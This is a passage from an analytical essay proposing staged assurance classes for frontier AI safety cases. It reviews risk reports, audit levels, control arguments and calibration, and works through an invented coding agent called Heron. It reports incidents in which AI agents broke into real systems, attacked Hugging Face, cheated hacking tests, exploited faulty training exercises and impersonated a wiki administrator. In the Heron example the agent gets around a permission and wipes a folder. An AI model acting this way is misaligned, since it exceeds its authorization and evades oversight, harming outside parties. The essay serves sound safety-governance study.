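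This is a sensible way to treat doubt. It follows the same logic as the worst-case formula of Bishop and colleagues, in which an expert's doubt about a claim adds to the risk that the claim allows. But a single word now describes both how dangerous the models are and how little the company knows about them, so someone who sees only the word "low" can't tell which of these changed.

Anthropic was also less sure of its rating for automated research, because its most concrete tests had run out of difficult tasks and no longer registered improvements in its models. Model 2, the newest model, was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, and staff were using it heavily. The evidence behind a cost estimate normally improves as the project advances, but the evidence behind Model 2's rating was weaker than that for its predecessors. A scheme that assumed each model's evidence was at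 least as mature as the last one's would have graded Model 2 too highly.

Another rating changed in retrospect. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Reviewers could not have found the gap by examining the argument's logic, because the argument depended on whether the safeguard worked, which someone had to check directly.

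Nobody outside Anthropic had formally reviewed the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to ask for an external review but had not done so. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should ask for one next time, which seems right, given that Anthropic admitted to the most uncertainty in this report.

### The incidents of summer 2026

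On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems three times. The models were taking part in hacking tests in another organization's test environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access.

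Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had built monitoring for its internal coding agents and tested the sandboxes it used for training. This work had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. For these, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. By his count, models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs before anyone at the company realized. Anthropic found the three break-ins only when an incident at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

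A much smaller test would probably have found no break-ins. Three in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If that rate applied equally to every run, a developer who carried out 3,000 runs would have had only a 6% chance of seeing even one break-in.

Anthropic's preliminary investigation points to two alignment failures. The models kept treating their surroundings as simulated after seeing evidence that they were real, and they would do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier documents, and in March METR listed cheating and over-eagerness among its reasons for doubting the alignment tests. Despite these warnings, the rating changed only after an incident.

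Anthropic suspects that faulty training exercises, which a model can pass only or most easily by cheating, contributed to the incidents. In April, it had frozen changes to its exercises for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of those in use. To test whether such exercises could be a cause, its researchers trained a model on 80 that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, which the company's released models did not do to the same degree. This is better evidence about causes than most safety cases contain, but another AI simulated the results of the models' actions, and a model might behave differently if it suspected this.

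OpenAI's incident was larger. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. OpenAI had underestimated its models' capabilities, which outsiders also had trouble measuring. A few weeks earlier, METR (2026) had tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

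Two METR employees and a contractor later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what had happened (METR, 2026). Observers had believed that one or two agents were responsible. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that some 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files about how to get past a hacking test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own account the same day.

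Early accounts of an incident can therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred. Comparing safety claims with outcomes requires investigators with access inside the company, because the outcome isn't obvious even after everyone knows that something went wrong.

OpenAI immediately paused certain uses of its frontier models in its research clusters, and later paused its reinforcement learning. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and halted its riskier training exercises for several weeks. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some exercises were still on hold until there was a manual review or a better classifier.

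By pausing, each company withdrew its earlier judgement that the work was safe to continue, and both deserve credit for doing so despite the real sacrifice involved. However, both paused because outsiders had been harmed. Nobody had stopped the work because a reviewer found a flaw in the argument for it, even though METR had found several in Anthropic's.

### Too few outcomes to measure calibration

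None of this proves Anthropic's ratings wrong. The company claimed that a catastrophe was very unlikely, and there has been no catastrophe. But the quiet is nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. After a year without one, the probability of the safer figure rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.9999}{0.9999 + 0.99} \approx 50.2\%$$

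A near miss can be much more informative. If an incident like those of July were four times as likely in the more dangerous case, seeing one would reduce the probability of the safer figure to about 20%. But the factor of four is invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real one. A reviewer who thought such incidents were equally likely in both cases would learn nothing from them.

Far too few claims about catastrophic risk have been published to measure their calibration, meaning whether claims made with 95% confidence, for example, turn out true about 95% of the time. Measuring this requires many claims, each with a stated confidence and a known outcome. RAND had 106 cost estimates to compare with finished plants. Anthropic has published five ratings for misalignment in less than a year, all about related models and based on much the same arguments, and none includes a probability.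 Even if "very low" meant 1%, supporting that figure at 95% confidence would require about 300 independent ratings with no catastrophe, which would take decades at this pace.

Smaller claims are more promising because they are settled sooner. Safety cases are full of statements that someone could check within months, such as that a classifier covers all traffic, that a test environment has no internet connection, or that a model won't be able to replace a junior researcher by May. A small number of these checks could reveal overconfidence. Suppose a developer makes 20 such claims at 95% confidence. It should expect one to fail. If its claims were true only 80% of the time, it would have just a 7% chance of seeing one failure or none.

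A few of these claims have known outcomes. The prediction that Opus 4.6 would not automate research looked sound three months later, but the classifiers had a gap and the test environments were open to the internet. These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because failures are more likely to make news than claims that hold. Only developers have the full list of outcomes. In September, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not told him how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized limits.

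## What would staged assurance classes for frontier AI look like?

Developers hold most of the records that would show how their safety claims turned out, so outsiders need access to those records to grade the claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of frontier developers. These levels are probably the closest thing yet published to staged classes. At each higher level, auditors see more and stay longer, and readers can put more trust in their conclusions.

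### Four levels of audit

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a little inside information | Weeks to a few months | The auditors found nothing glaring, but they largely took the company's word |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | A partial view inside key systems; samples of training logs; safety cases; staff interviews | Months at least | The auditors relied mainly on evidence they gathered, and would catch sloppiness but not sustained concealment |
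| AAL-3 (high) | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | The conclusion is very likely true unless the company is deceiving people with great skill |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous | The conclusion should hold even if the company is trying hard to cheat |

After an AAL-1 audit, the auditors might report that they found no evidence, in three weeks of queries, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, they might report that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues envision AAL-4 for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

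They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They leave open who should reach AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 they judged that nobody could yet carry out audits at those two levels, though AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer, so access is probably a bigger obstacle than money.

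An AAL describes how sure the auditors are of their findings, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels also don't depend on development phase, so a model in training and a model with a hundred million users could both get an AAL-2 audit. In safety-case terms, an AAL mostly measures how independent the evidence is and how hard someone has tried to overturn it, which is only part of evidence maturity.

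Brundage and colleagues also warn against grading one model at a time. Auditors may find a company's best-known product well controlled but never see an internal tool with much broader permissions, or they may check a configuration that the company changes the following week. They therefore want audits to cover the whole company. A staged class can't do this because it covers only one system in one setting. A good class for a public model is no evidence about an unreleased model on the same servers.

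*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to development phases. In this prototype, assessors rate each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4, and the system gets its lowest stage rating. A rating of 1 means only that the assessors had too little access to judge, so a company that refuses access to one stage gets a 1 overall. A 2 means they had access and found the company fell short of baseline industry expectations. The ratings compare a company's work with industry practice but don't limit how confident the company may be in a safety claim.

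*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) also has a staged procedure that ends in a readiness record, but the procedure classifies parts of an engineering workflow. For each part, engineers ask whether a conventional tool already does the job, whether AI would add enough to be worth using, and whether an AI's output may be used as the finished product.

### Safety cases that go out of date

A safety case describes a system at a particular time. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a bigger problem for AI than for aircraft, because manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas AI companies keep retraining their models and giving them new tools. Each change can invalidate the evidence gathered before it. Many organizations also build products on another company's model, which that company may change without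 telling them.

Lee and colleagues build on the work of Cârlan and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, which connect the claims in a safety case to live measurements. If a developer claimed that a monitor catches at least 99% of staged attacks, software could recalculate the figure every night. If it fell to 97%, the software would flag the claim and every claim that depended on it, so the safety team would know which part of the argument to repair. Lee and colleagues would add a tool for government bodies or accredited outsiders to check each version, and a registry of approved versions so they could trace changes.

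This would catch some failures much sooner than an annual review. But it works only for claims that can be measured continuously, and nobody can continuously measure whether a model has hidden aims. It also doesn't establish how much confidence the original claim deserved, so a developer could keep a safety case up to date without correcting its overconfidence.

An older paper addressed the strength of the arguments themselves. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted them into four types and compared each to a reason for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond:

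- **Inability:** the robber is an infant who can't walk. The AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The AI might be capable of it, but monitoring and restrictions prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber is strongly committed to obeying the law. The AI could do it but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** the manager of a security service vouches for the diamond's safety. An AI adviser with a proven record judges that the system is safe.

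They then rated sixteen specific arguments as weak, moderate or strong on three scales: how soon anyone could use the argument, how strong it could be at best, and how capable a model it could still cover. No argument was rated strong on all three. Tests of dangerous capabilities, the usual basis for an inability argument, were rated strong for the evidence they could provide but weak for covering more capable models. An AI able to do half of a rich country's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, which would make an inability argument false.

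Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the four types of argument in order as their models improved. The first step has held up well. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini in 2025 was an inability argument, and by late 2026 OpenAI relied mainly on containment and monitoring for models in training. A developer can therefore lose its best argument because its model got better, which is the main reason an AI system's assurance class has to be able to fall. Cost engineers seldom have this problem, since finishing the drawings for a refinery doesn't make the earlier drawings worthless.

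In the Alignment Forum discussion *New report safety cases for AI*, a commenter objected that the ratings could mislead. One of the highest-rated arguments relied on models reasoning in readable text. The commenter said its high practicality rating described the current version of the method, which was not yet strong, while its high strength rating described a version that was not yet practical. Clymer and colleagues did label the rating "maximum strength". The objection still matters for a confidence ceiling, because if a regulator bases the ceiling on what a method could achieve one day, developers will claim that much confidence now.

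None of these schemes ties a confidence ceiling to a development phase, and there appears to be no published scheme that does.

### Five illustrative classes

The following scheme is the author's own illustration. Nobody has tested it, and all its figures are invented. It copies the five-class structure of cost estimates but uses letters to avoid confusion with the numbered cost classes. The classes run from E, for a planned model, to A, for one in wide monitored use.

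All the numerical claims concern an AI agent that writes and runs code, so that the figures are comparable. Each claim sets an upper limit on the share of tasks in which the agent does something seriously harmful without permission. The claims in each class are about the next phase of development, because developers use evidence from the current phase to make a decision about the next.

| Class | Phase | Essential evidence | What the developer may make claims about |
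|---|---|---|---|
| E | Planned | Intended uses and setting; forecasts from earlier models, with the errors in past forecasts; drills of the containment equipment | The equipment; a safety *target* for the model |
| D | In training | Tests on the current version; monitoring records; a second team's attempts to draw out hidden abilities | Behaviour in limited use by staff |
| C | Used by some staff | Graded records of real staff work; an AAL-1 audit | Behaviour with a small group of customers |
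| B | Released to some users | Monitored customer use; attacks staged by outsiders; an AAL-2 audit | Behaviour in general use |
| A | In wide monitored use | Incident reports; continuous monitoring; a comparison of the developer's past claims with what happened | Continued behaviour in general use |

| Class | Confidence ceiling | Decision it may support | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | No figure for the model's behaviour | Start training in a sealed environment | 6 months |
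| D | 80% that the rate is below 1 in 100 | Let some staff use it | 1 month |
| C | 90% that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Release it to some users | 3 months |
| B | 95% that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 | Release it widely | 3 months |
| A | 99% that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 | Keep it in wide use | 6 months |

A developer may always claim less than the ceiling. It may claim that much only if its evidence supports the figure.

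In the early classes, the ceiling is well below what the test count alone would allow. About 160 tests without a failure are enough, by the formula for a clean run, for 80% confidence in a rate below 1 in 100, and a team could run those in an afternoon. The ceiling for Class D stays at that level however many tests the team runs, because the tests took place in a sealed environment and the decision is about real work by staff, who will ask for things the testers never thought of. The ceiling rises as the evidence comes to resemble the use the developer wants to approve.

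With these ceilings, the worst-case formula of Bishop and colleagues puts the chance of harm on the next task at no more than about 21% for Class D, 10% for Class C, 5% for Class B and 1% for Class A. Moving up a class lowers this limit mainly because it allows more confidence.

The ceilings don't apply to equipment that works equally well however capable the model is, such as a switch that cuts the power to a computer. Ordinary engineering limits are enough for such equipment. The ceilings still apply to a software sandbox, because a more capable model may escape from it.

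A safety case is unclassified if the developer hasn't said what the model is for, who will use it and what tools it will have, because a reviewer then can't list the harms to look for. It is also unclassified if a key part of the argument has no evidence yet or its terms have no clear meaning. An unclassified case carries no confidence figure and supports only the work needed to classify it. The fictional RobotCorp's safety case lacked evidence for a key part of its argument, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that nobody had adequately defined "stealth" or "basic situational awareness". A planned model can still reach Class E without test results, provided that the plan is specific.

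### Rules for assigning a class

As with cost estimates, there are no half classes. A developer whose evidence meets every requirement for Class C and most of those for Class B has a Class C safety case. The developer may list exceptions if minor documents are late, but a label of "nearly Class B" would soon become a separate class with no agreed ceiling on confidence.

The weakest essential evidence sets the class. Evidence is essential if the top-level claim could be false without it. This rule resembles the lowest-stage rule in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. When every part of an argument must hold, nobody can be more confident in the whole than in the weakest part. Averaging would let a developer offset missing evidence about model theft with more tests of something else.

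A developer could improve its class by leaving a kind of harm out of the list of essential evidence, so in this scheme people outside the company would write the list. They would also write what Clymer and colleagues call a risk case, which sets out how the system could cause a catastrophe, so that reviewers hear arguments both for and against the system.

A class applies to one version of a model with one set of tools. When the developer retrains the model substantially or its abilities jump, the new version gets the highest class that evidence about *that version* supports. The developer can reuse older results if it explains how the versions differ and the reviewers agree that the differences don't matter. Giving the model more tools or letting it work unsupervised for longer also counts as a change, even if the model itself stays the same. Boeing's MCAS assessment went wrong because it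 didn't properly account for a change of this kind.

Deciding how big a change must be to lower a model's class is much harder. If every small correction lowered the class, no model would ever leave Class D, and developers would have a reason to put off safety fixes. But if only a complete retraining counted, a developer could transform a model through many small changes without lowering its class. Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lapse after material changes, and they acknowledge that there is no consensus on what counts as material. The two triggers in the illustration are a new round of reinforcement learning and a gain of more than ten percentage points on an agreed set of hacking tasks since the last grading. Because the gain is measured from the last grading, small gains eventually add up to a trigger.

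Classes also expire even when nothing obvious has changed, because attackers learn and users find new uses. If the developer doesn't renew a class with fresh evidence, the system drops one class and the developer has to reduce access to match. The six-month limit for Class A copies an existing practice. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and it must revise them if further training changes what a model can do. Class D lasts only a month because a model changes quickly during training.

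The possible harm sets a separate minimum confidence for each decision:

| Worst harm that a failure could plausibly cause | Minimum confidence |
|---|---|
| Damage that staff can undo within a day | 80% |
| Permanent losses for some customers | 90% |
| More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses | 99% |

The last row uses the threshold for severe harm that the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case chose. The principle that a safety case should be more detailed the more critical, novel and uncertain the system is is an old one, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a general expectation. Aviation authorities apply a related principle, using a grid that requires worse outcomes to be less likely.

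The ceiling limits what a developer may claim based on its evidence. A developer can go ahead only if its supported claim, after the ceiling is applied, still reaches the minimum set by the danger. It must also show that the number of failures its bound allows would be tolerable at the expected scale of use.

### One model's progress through the classes

Suppose a company plans a coding agent called Heron. Its first safety case, in January, describes it as "a general assistant for businesses". The outside reviewers can't tell whether Heron will draft letters or manage a bank's servers, so they leave the case unclassified.

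The company rewrites the safety case in February. Heron will write and run code, first for 200 staff and then for 50 customers. The training computers will have no connection to the outside, and engineers have tested the emergency power cut 5,000 times without a failure, which supports 99% confidence that the power cut fails less than once in 1,000 times. The reviewers accept that the isolation and the power cut together meet the 99% minimum, which would apply if Heron unexpectedly became good enough at hacking to do severe harm. The case reaches Class E, and training starts. The company may state a target of fewer than one harmful action in 10,000 tasks, but may not say how likely it is to meet that target.

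By April, Heron has passed 600 tests with no harmful action. The company could use the usual formula to claim 95% confidence that the rate of harmful actions is below 1 in 200. The Class D ceiling limits the claim to 80% confidence in a rate below 1 in 100. That is enough for the next step, because the 200 staff will work on copies of files and can restore anything Heron deletes.

By July, staff have given Heron 5,000 real tasks, again with no harmful action. These results would support confidence up to the Class C ceiling. But the outside auditors have not yet seen the records of overnight jobs, which customers will also want Heron to do. The audit is essential evidence, so the case stays at Class D, and the company renews it at the end of the month with the latest staff records. When the auditors finish in August, Heron moves to Class C and the company releases it to the 50 customers, who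 could permanently lose data if it failed. Releasing it to them requires 90% confidence, which is the Class C ceiling.

In October, the company gives Heron another round of reinforcement learning so that it can work alone for several days. Its score on the hacking tasks rises from 45% to 62%. Either change alone would trigger a new grading. The new version falls to Class D because all the records of staff and customer use come from the old one. Customers keep the old version, which still holds Class C, and only staff may use the new one.

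After 800 tasks, the new version gets around a blocked permission and wipes a shared folder. Its failure rate alone would still allow staff to use it, since one failure in 800 tasks implies, at 80% confidence, a rate no worse than about 1 in 270. The reviewers suspend Class D anyway. No test had checked whether the agent would work around its permissions, so the incident is a defeater for the claim that the tests covered the main dangers. The company retrains Heron and restarts the count. The repaired version will need to complete about 2,300 staff tasks without a failure to meet the failure-rate requirement for Class C.

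OpenAI went through something similar in 2026, when it paused staff access to its model for long tasks. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. The company judged the misses to be minor, so it restored limited access. In the illustrative scheme, the model would have lost Class D and then regained it. OpenAI had no such scheme, and its own staff decided when the new evidence was good enough.

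Heron is back at Class C by February and goes to the 50 customers. By May, it has taken no harmful action in the 40,000 monitored tasks they have given it, outsiders have staged attacks on it, and an AAL-2 audit is complete. The safety case reaches Class B, and the company asks to release Heron to everyone.

The reviewers refuse wide release because it requires 99% confidence and the Class B ceiling is 95%. The requirement is 99% because Heron is now good enough at hacking that criminals who took control of it could shut down a large hosting company and cause more than $1 billion in losses. Another 6,000 clean tasks would bring the total to 46,000, which by arithmetic alone would support 99% confidence in the same bound. The ceiling would still be 95%, because how 50 chosen customers use Heron is poor evidence of what criminals around the world would try.

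Only Class A allows 99%, and the evidence for Class A comes from wide use, so the company can't release the model without evidence that it could get only by releasing it. A developer can sometimes gather evidence from something smaller first, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it used smaller training runs to learn more before going ahead with its largest one. That works less well for Heron, because a small release doesn't attract the same attackers as a large one.

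The company's other option is to reduce the harm a failure could do. It removes Heron's network tools from the general version and enforces this on separate computers that the agent can't reach. Vetted security teams keep the full version under the limited release. The reviewers agree that the worst plausible harm from the general version is now permanent losses for some customers. The minimum confidence for that level of harm is 90%, so Class B is enough.

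Within three months, the public has given the general version 3 million tasks, and 12 of them have ended in serious harm. A clean record is no longer realistic at this scale, but the company can now measure the rate directly, at 1 in 250,000. After allowing for chance, it can be 99% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 130,000. The rest of the evidence is also in order, so the general version moves to Class A, with a permitted claim of 1 in 100,000. The company still can't give everyone the network tools, because Heron did not have them in any of those tasks.

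## What are the strongest arguments for and against staged classes?

Heron, the invented coding agent, took fifteen months to get from the start of training to general release, and the general version still lacked its network tools. A company would want to know what it had gained from that delay. There appears to be no published scheme for staged classes, so nobody seems to have argued for or against one directly. But safety engineers, auditors and AI researchers have long disagreed about graded assurance, about numbers in safety cases, and about whether AI is ready for either.

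### Modest evidence for modest decisions

The best argument for staged classes is probably that developers have to act before they know much, so a rule that accepts weak evidence for a small step is more useful than one that demands strong evidence for every step. When Heron's only users were staff working on copies of files, 80% confidence was enough, and the trial produced evidence that no test could have. A single high standard would have stopped the trial or tempted the company to describe weak evidence as strong.

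Engineers in other fields already grade assurance. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that not every system needs the highest level, and they want principled ways to make the lower levels cheaper. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, provides an example. Developers must write both high-level and detailed requirements at Levels A to C, but only high-level ones at the less critical Level D. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this leaves a wider gap between the program and its requirements, which makes a reviewer less confident. The lower confidence is acceptable because failures of Level D software are less serious.

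However, these levels depend on how much harm a failure could do, and they don't rise as the project matures. Software that could crash an airliner is Level A from the day its engineers start designing it, and airlines don't carry passengers with it at Level D while waiting for better evidence. So the precedent supports matching evidence to how dangerous a decision is, which justifies matching it to the development phase only if early decisions really are less dangerous.

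In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. By that test, Heron's staff trial was a modest decision because of the backup copies, and its early timing was irrelevant. The argument for staged classes works for modest decisions, but a scheme would do better to define such decisions by whether people could recover from them than by when they are made.

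### When the first decision is the dangerous one

A critic can fairly say that staged classes have the order backwards and make low confidence look normal when it should alarm people. Unlike a half-built reactor, which contains no fuel, a half-trained model may be able to break into other people's computers. If a developer expects a model to become that capable during training, the decision to start may require 99% confidence, but at that stage Class E allows no figure for the model's behaviour.

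A defender would answer that the developer should instead make a claim about the model's containment. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, which is a much stronger argument than a calculation that a core with plenty of it would be very unlikely to melt into a dangerous shape. Training on computers with no outside connection supports an argument a little like the first, while a software sandbox supports one more like the second. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that critical systems need different methods from everyday ones, not just more effort with the same methods. A developer that needs 99% confidence before training should therefore work on isolation, because another million tests of an unfinished model won't provide that confidence.

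This answer works for training but not once staff start to use the model. Staff want the model to read their code and messages, so most of the isolation has to be removed. If the model could do severe harm, the illustrative scheme requires 99% confidence and Class D allows only 80%, so the scheme would bar staff from using it. Some people would call that the right result, but the developer may want the model's help with safety research and other work, and its competitors may not be waiting. Reviewers would face heavy pressure to make an exception, as GAO does for satellites.

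So the objection succeeds against any scheme meant to carry a dangerous model smoothly from training to release. But it doesn't justify a looser limit on the confidence a safety case can claim, because the fact that a decision needs high confidence isn't evidence that anyone has it.

### Overclaiming and the price of candour

Supporters would also expect classes to curb overclaiming. However, a ceiling on confidence can only lower a stated number, and the best-known claims don't include one. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini came with no analysis of confidence, and Anthropic rates risk in words. Classes would therefore help first by making developers either state a figure or accept that their case is unclassified. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends a milder version, in which reviewers ask the developer for a confidence assessment or, failing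 that, for the parts of the case it thinks are weakest. Reviewers should ideally identify the weak parts themselves before reading the developer's answer.

A drawback of publishing a ceiling is that every developer may claim it. If Class D allows 80%, then 80% is likely to appear in every Class D safety case, good or bad, much as preset accuracy ranges persist in cost estimating. An 80% ceiling might also be too high, because Bloomfield and Rushby think that random testing, red-teaming (staged attacks) and the other black-box methods now used on AI models deliver "very low confidence". Reviewers could limit these problems by making developers justify their figure starting from zero, but they may not have the time.

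Classes might also let developers admit uncertainty without being penalized. A company that wrote "80% confident" now would look reckless beside a competitor that wrote "very low risk", even if it were only being more candid. If every model at the same phase had a similar ceiling on confidence, the low figure would seem normal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did something like this for a whole field in 2024, when it told readers not to expect high confidence from that year's sketches of safety cases. It said nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the day.

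Like reviewers, customers and investors punish candour, but they may not care what is normal for the phase. Companies may also overrate a system's class, as cost estimators overrated a project's class when they could not easily shade the accuracy range. Still, a class is easier to check than a confidence figure, because it depends on facts such as whether the auditors have seen the records of Heron's overnight jobs. I don't expect much from a voluntary label, which would mostly hurt the first company to use it honestly, but a class that outsiders assign to every competitor could reduce the penalty for candour.

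### Comparable documents, and badges

Staged classes could make safety documents easier to compare. In a review of the field at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often leave out how outside evaluators did their tests, and sometimes don't name the evaluators at all. Most evaluators worked under confidential contracts and had no more access to a model than an ordinary user. If every Class C safety case had to contain the same kinds of evidence, a reader could at least see that one developer had graded records of staff use and another did not.

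A model's class letter reflects the evidence about it, not how dangerous it is. Two Class C models could pose very different risks if one writes code for 200 staff and the other runs laboratory equipment. Readers would probably still mistake the letters for a ranking of danger.

Companies could also use their class as a marketing badge. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue that current approaches to auditing can do active harm. They say that internal audits easily turn into safety-washing, external audits need credible standards, and standards that the industry writes for itself lack credibility. The illustrative scheme is open to this criticism because Class C requires only an AAL-1 audit, which can't detect undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment, or gaps between a company's documents and its practice. A company could accurately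 advertise "Class C, independently audited" and still mislead most of its customers.

Developers may also read a class as permission. The scheme lists the decisions that each class "may support", but a company that has supplied everything the class requires will feel entitled to proceed, and a reviewer who still has a doubt will have to justify that doubt. A real company would have contested the suspension of Heron's Class D.

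Expiry dates help, as does a rule against publishing a class letter without its restrictions. Refusing some applicants would help more, because customers learn nothing from a label that every applicant receives. The danger that classes become badges is real, but it mainly concerns who awards them. Anthropic's phrase "very low" already works as a kind of badge, with no published list of evidence behind it.

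### Evidence that can't keep up

Cost classes assume that a project becomes better defined over time, but each round of training can give an AI model new abilities that nobody has tested. The scheme allows for this by letting classes fall, though Heron's own figures show that the result could be awkward.

Heron's staff completed about 5,000 tasks in three months. At that pace, the 2,300 clean tasks needed to support the Class C ceiling take about six weeks. The 50 customers later completed 40,000 tasks in about three months, so the 30,000 clean tasks needed to support the Class B ceiling take around ten weeks. A company that retrained its model substantially every month would therefore never get a current version past Class D. An AAL-2 audit takes even longer, months at least, and Class B expires after three months, so the auditors might finish auditing a version whose class has already expired.

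Changes outside the model matter too. Brundage and colleagues mention relaxing a filter's threshold or sending some users' requests to a different model. They say the conclusions of an AAL-1 audit go out of date quickly.

A developer could gather evidence faster by running more tasks in parallel, or could reuse evidence from the previous version. Only reuse would work with monthly retraining, and it depends on how much the rate of harmful actions changes between versions. Developers could investigate this now by comparing the rate before and after each of their last ten substantial updates. If it rarely changed by more than a factor of two, old evidence would deserve considerable weight, but if it sometimes rose tenfold, reviewers would be right to start again.

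Without such results, the objection defeats the idea that every version should go through every class in turn. Slower retraining may be a benefit for new capabilities, as defenders could argue, but safety fixes also involve retraining, and delaying them reduces safety as well as costing money.

### Numbers without a track record

Some cost-estimate ranges are based on what finished plants actually cost. AI safety claims have no comparable record of outcomes, so any ceiling on the confidence allowed at each stage would begin as a guess.

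The lowest confidence ceilings are guesses that could soon be tested. In a Class D case, a developer claims with up to 80% confidence that harmful actions will occur in fewer than 1 in 100 staff tasks. A few thousand tasks would show whether the claim was right. Suppose five developers each have four versions graded in a year, and all claim 80% confidence. If they are well calibrated, about 16 of the 20 claims should hold, and there is only a 3% chance that 12 or fewer will. If their claims hold only 60% of the time, that chance is 58%. One year of results would therefore reveal serious overconfidence slightly more often than not, and a second year would improve the odds.

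That works only if developers report the failures, because a count of settled claims that left them out would make every ceiling look safer than it was. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, describes an incident in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. From 26 May, some edited under a near-copy of an administrator's name that contained one Cyrillic letter. OpenAI apparently knew about the incident for months before the public did.

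No such remedy exists for catastrophic harm. The 99% ceiling would remain a judgement for the foreseeable future, so the objection succeeds in that case.

A related worry is that a number looks more certain than the judgement behind it. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give the example of the Challenger disaster. Engineers had serious doubts about the shuttle's O-ring seals in cold weather, while managers relied on precise estimates that understated the uncertainty. But words can also be misread, as when planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that numbers can suppress judgement when used carelessly but can sharpen it when used with care. They expect numbers to be especially useful for graded levels of assurance, where somebody has to decide how much confidence to give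 up for a lower cost.

They also no longer recommend the sum of doubts or the product for general use, although both suit some arguments. Barrett and colleagues borrowed these two methods for their cyberattack example. The new method depends on why an argument has several parts. Parts that cover separate hazards call for something like an average, while parts that address the same worry in different ways can together give more confidence than any one of them alone.

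Averages are easy to abuse. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, showed how with a two-part argument. If one part has 95% confidence and the other 50%, the average is 72.5%. Split the strong part into ten pieces, each at 95%, and the average becomes

$$\frac{10 \times 95\% + 50\%}{11} \approx 90.9\%$$

although nobody has learned anything. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, and expect that honest assessors would have less confidence in each small piece than in the whole. That seems right for an engineer who wants to know the answer. A developer that wants a better class has a reason to contrive.

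Bloomfield and Rushby's main protection is to allow numbers only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters. This rule is sensible, but few published frontier cases would qualify for a number under it, so staged classes would leave most of them unclassified. DeepMind's case still had open defeaters after a three-month review, and many of the claims in Anthropic's reports had problems in their reasoning.

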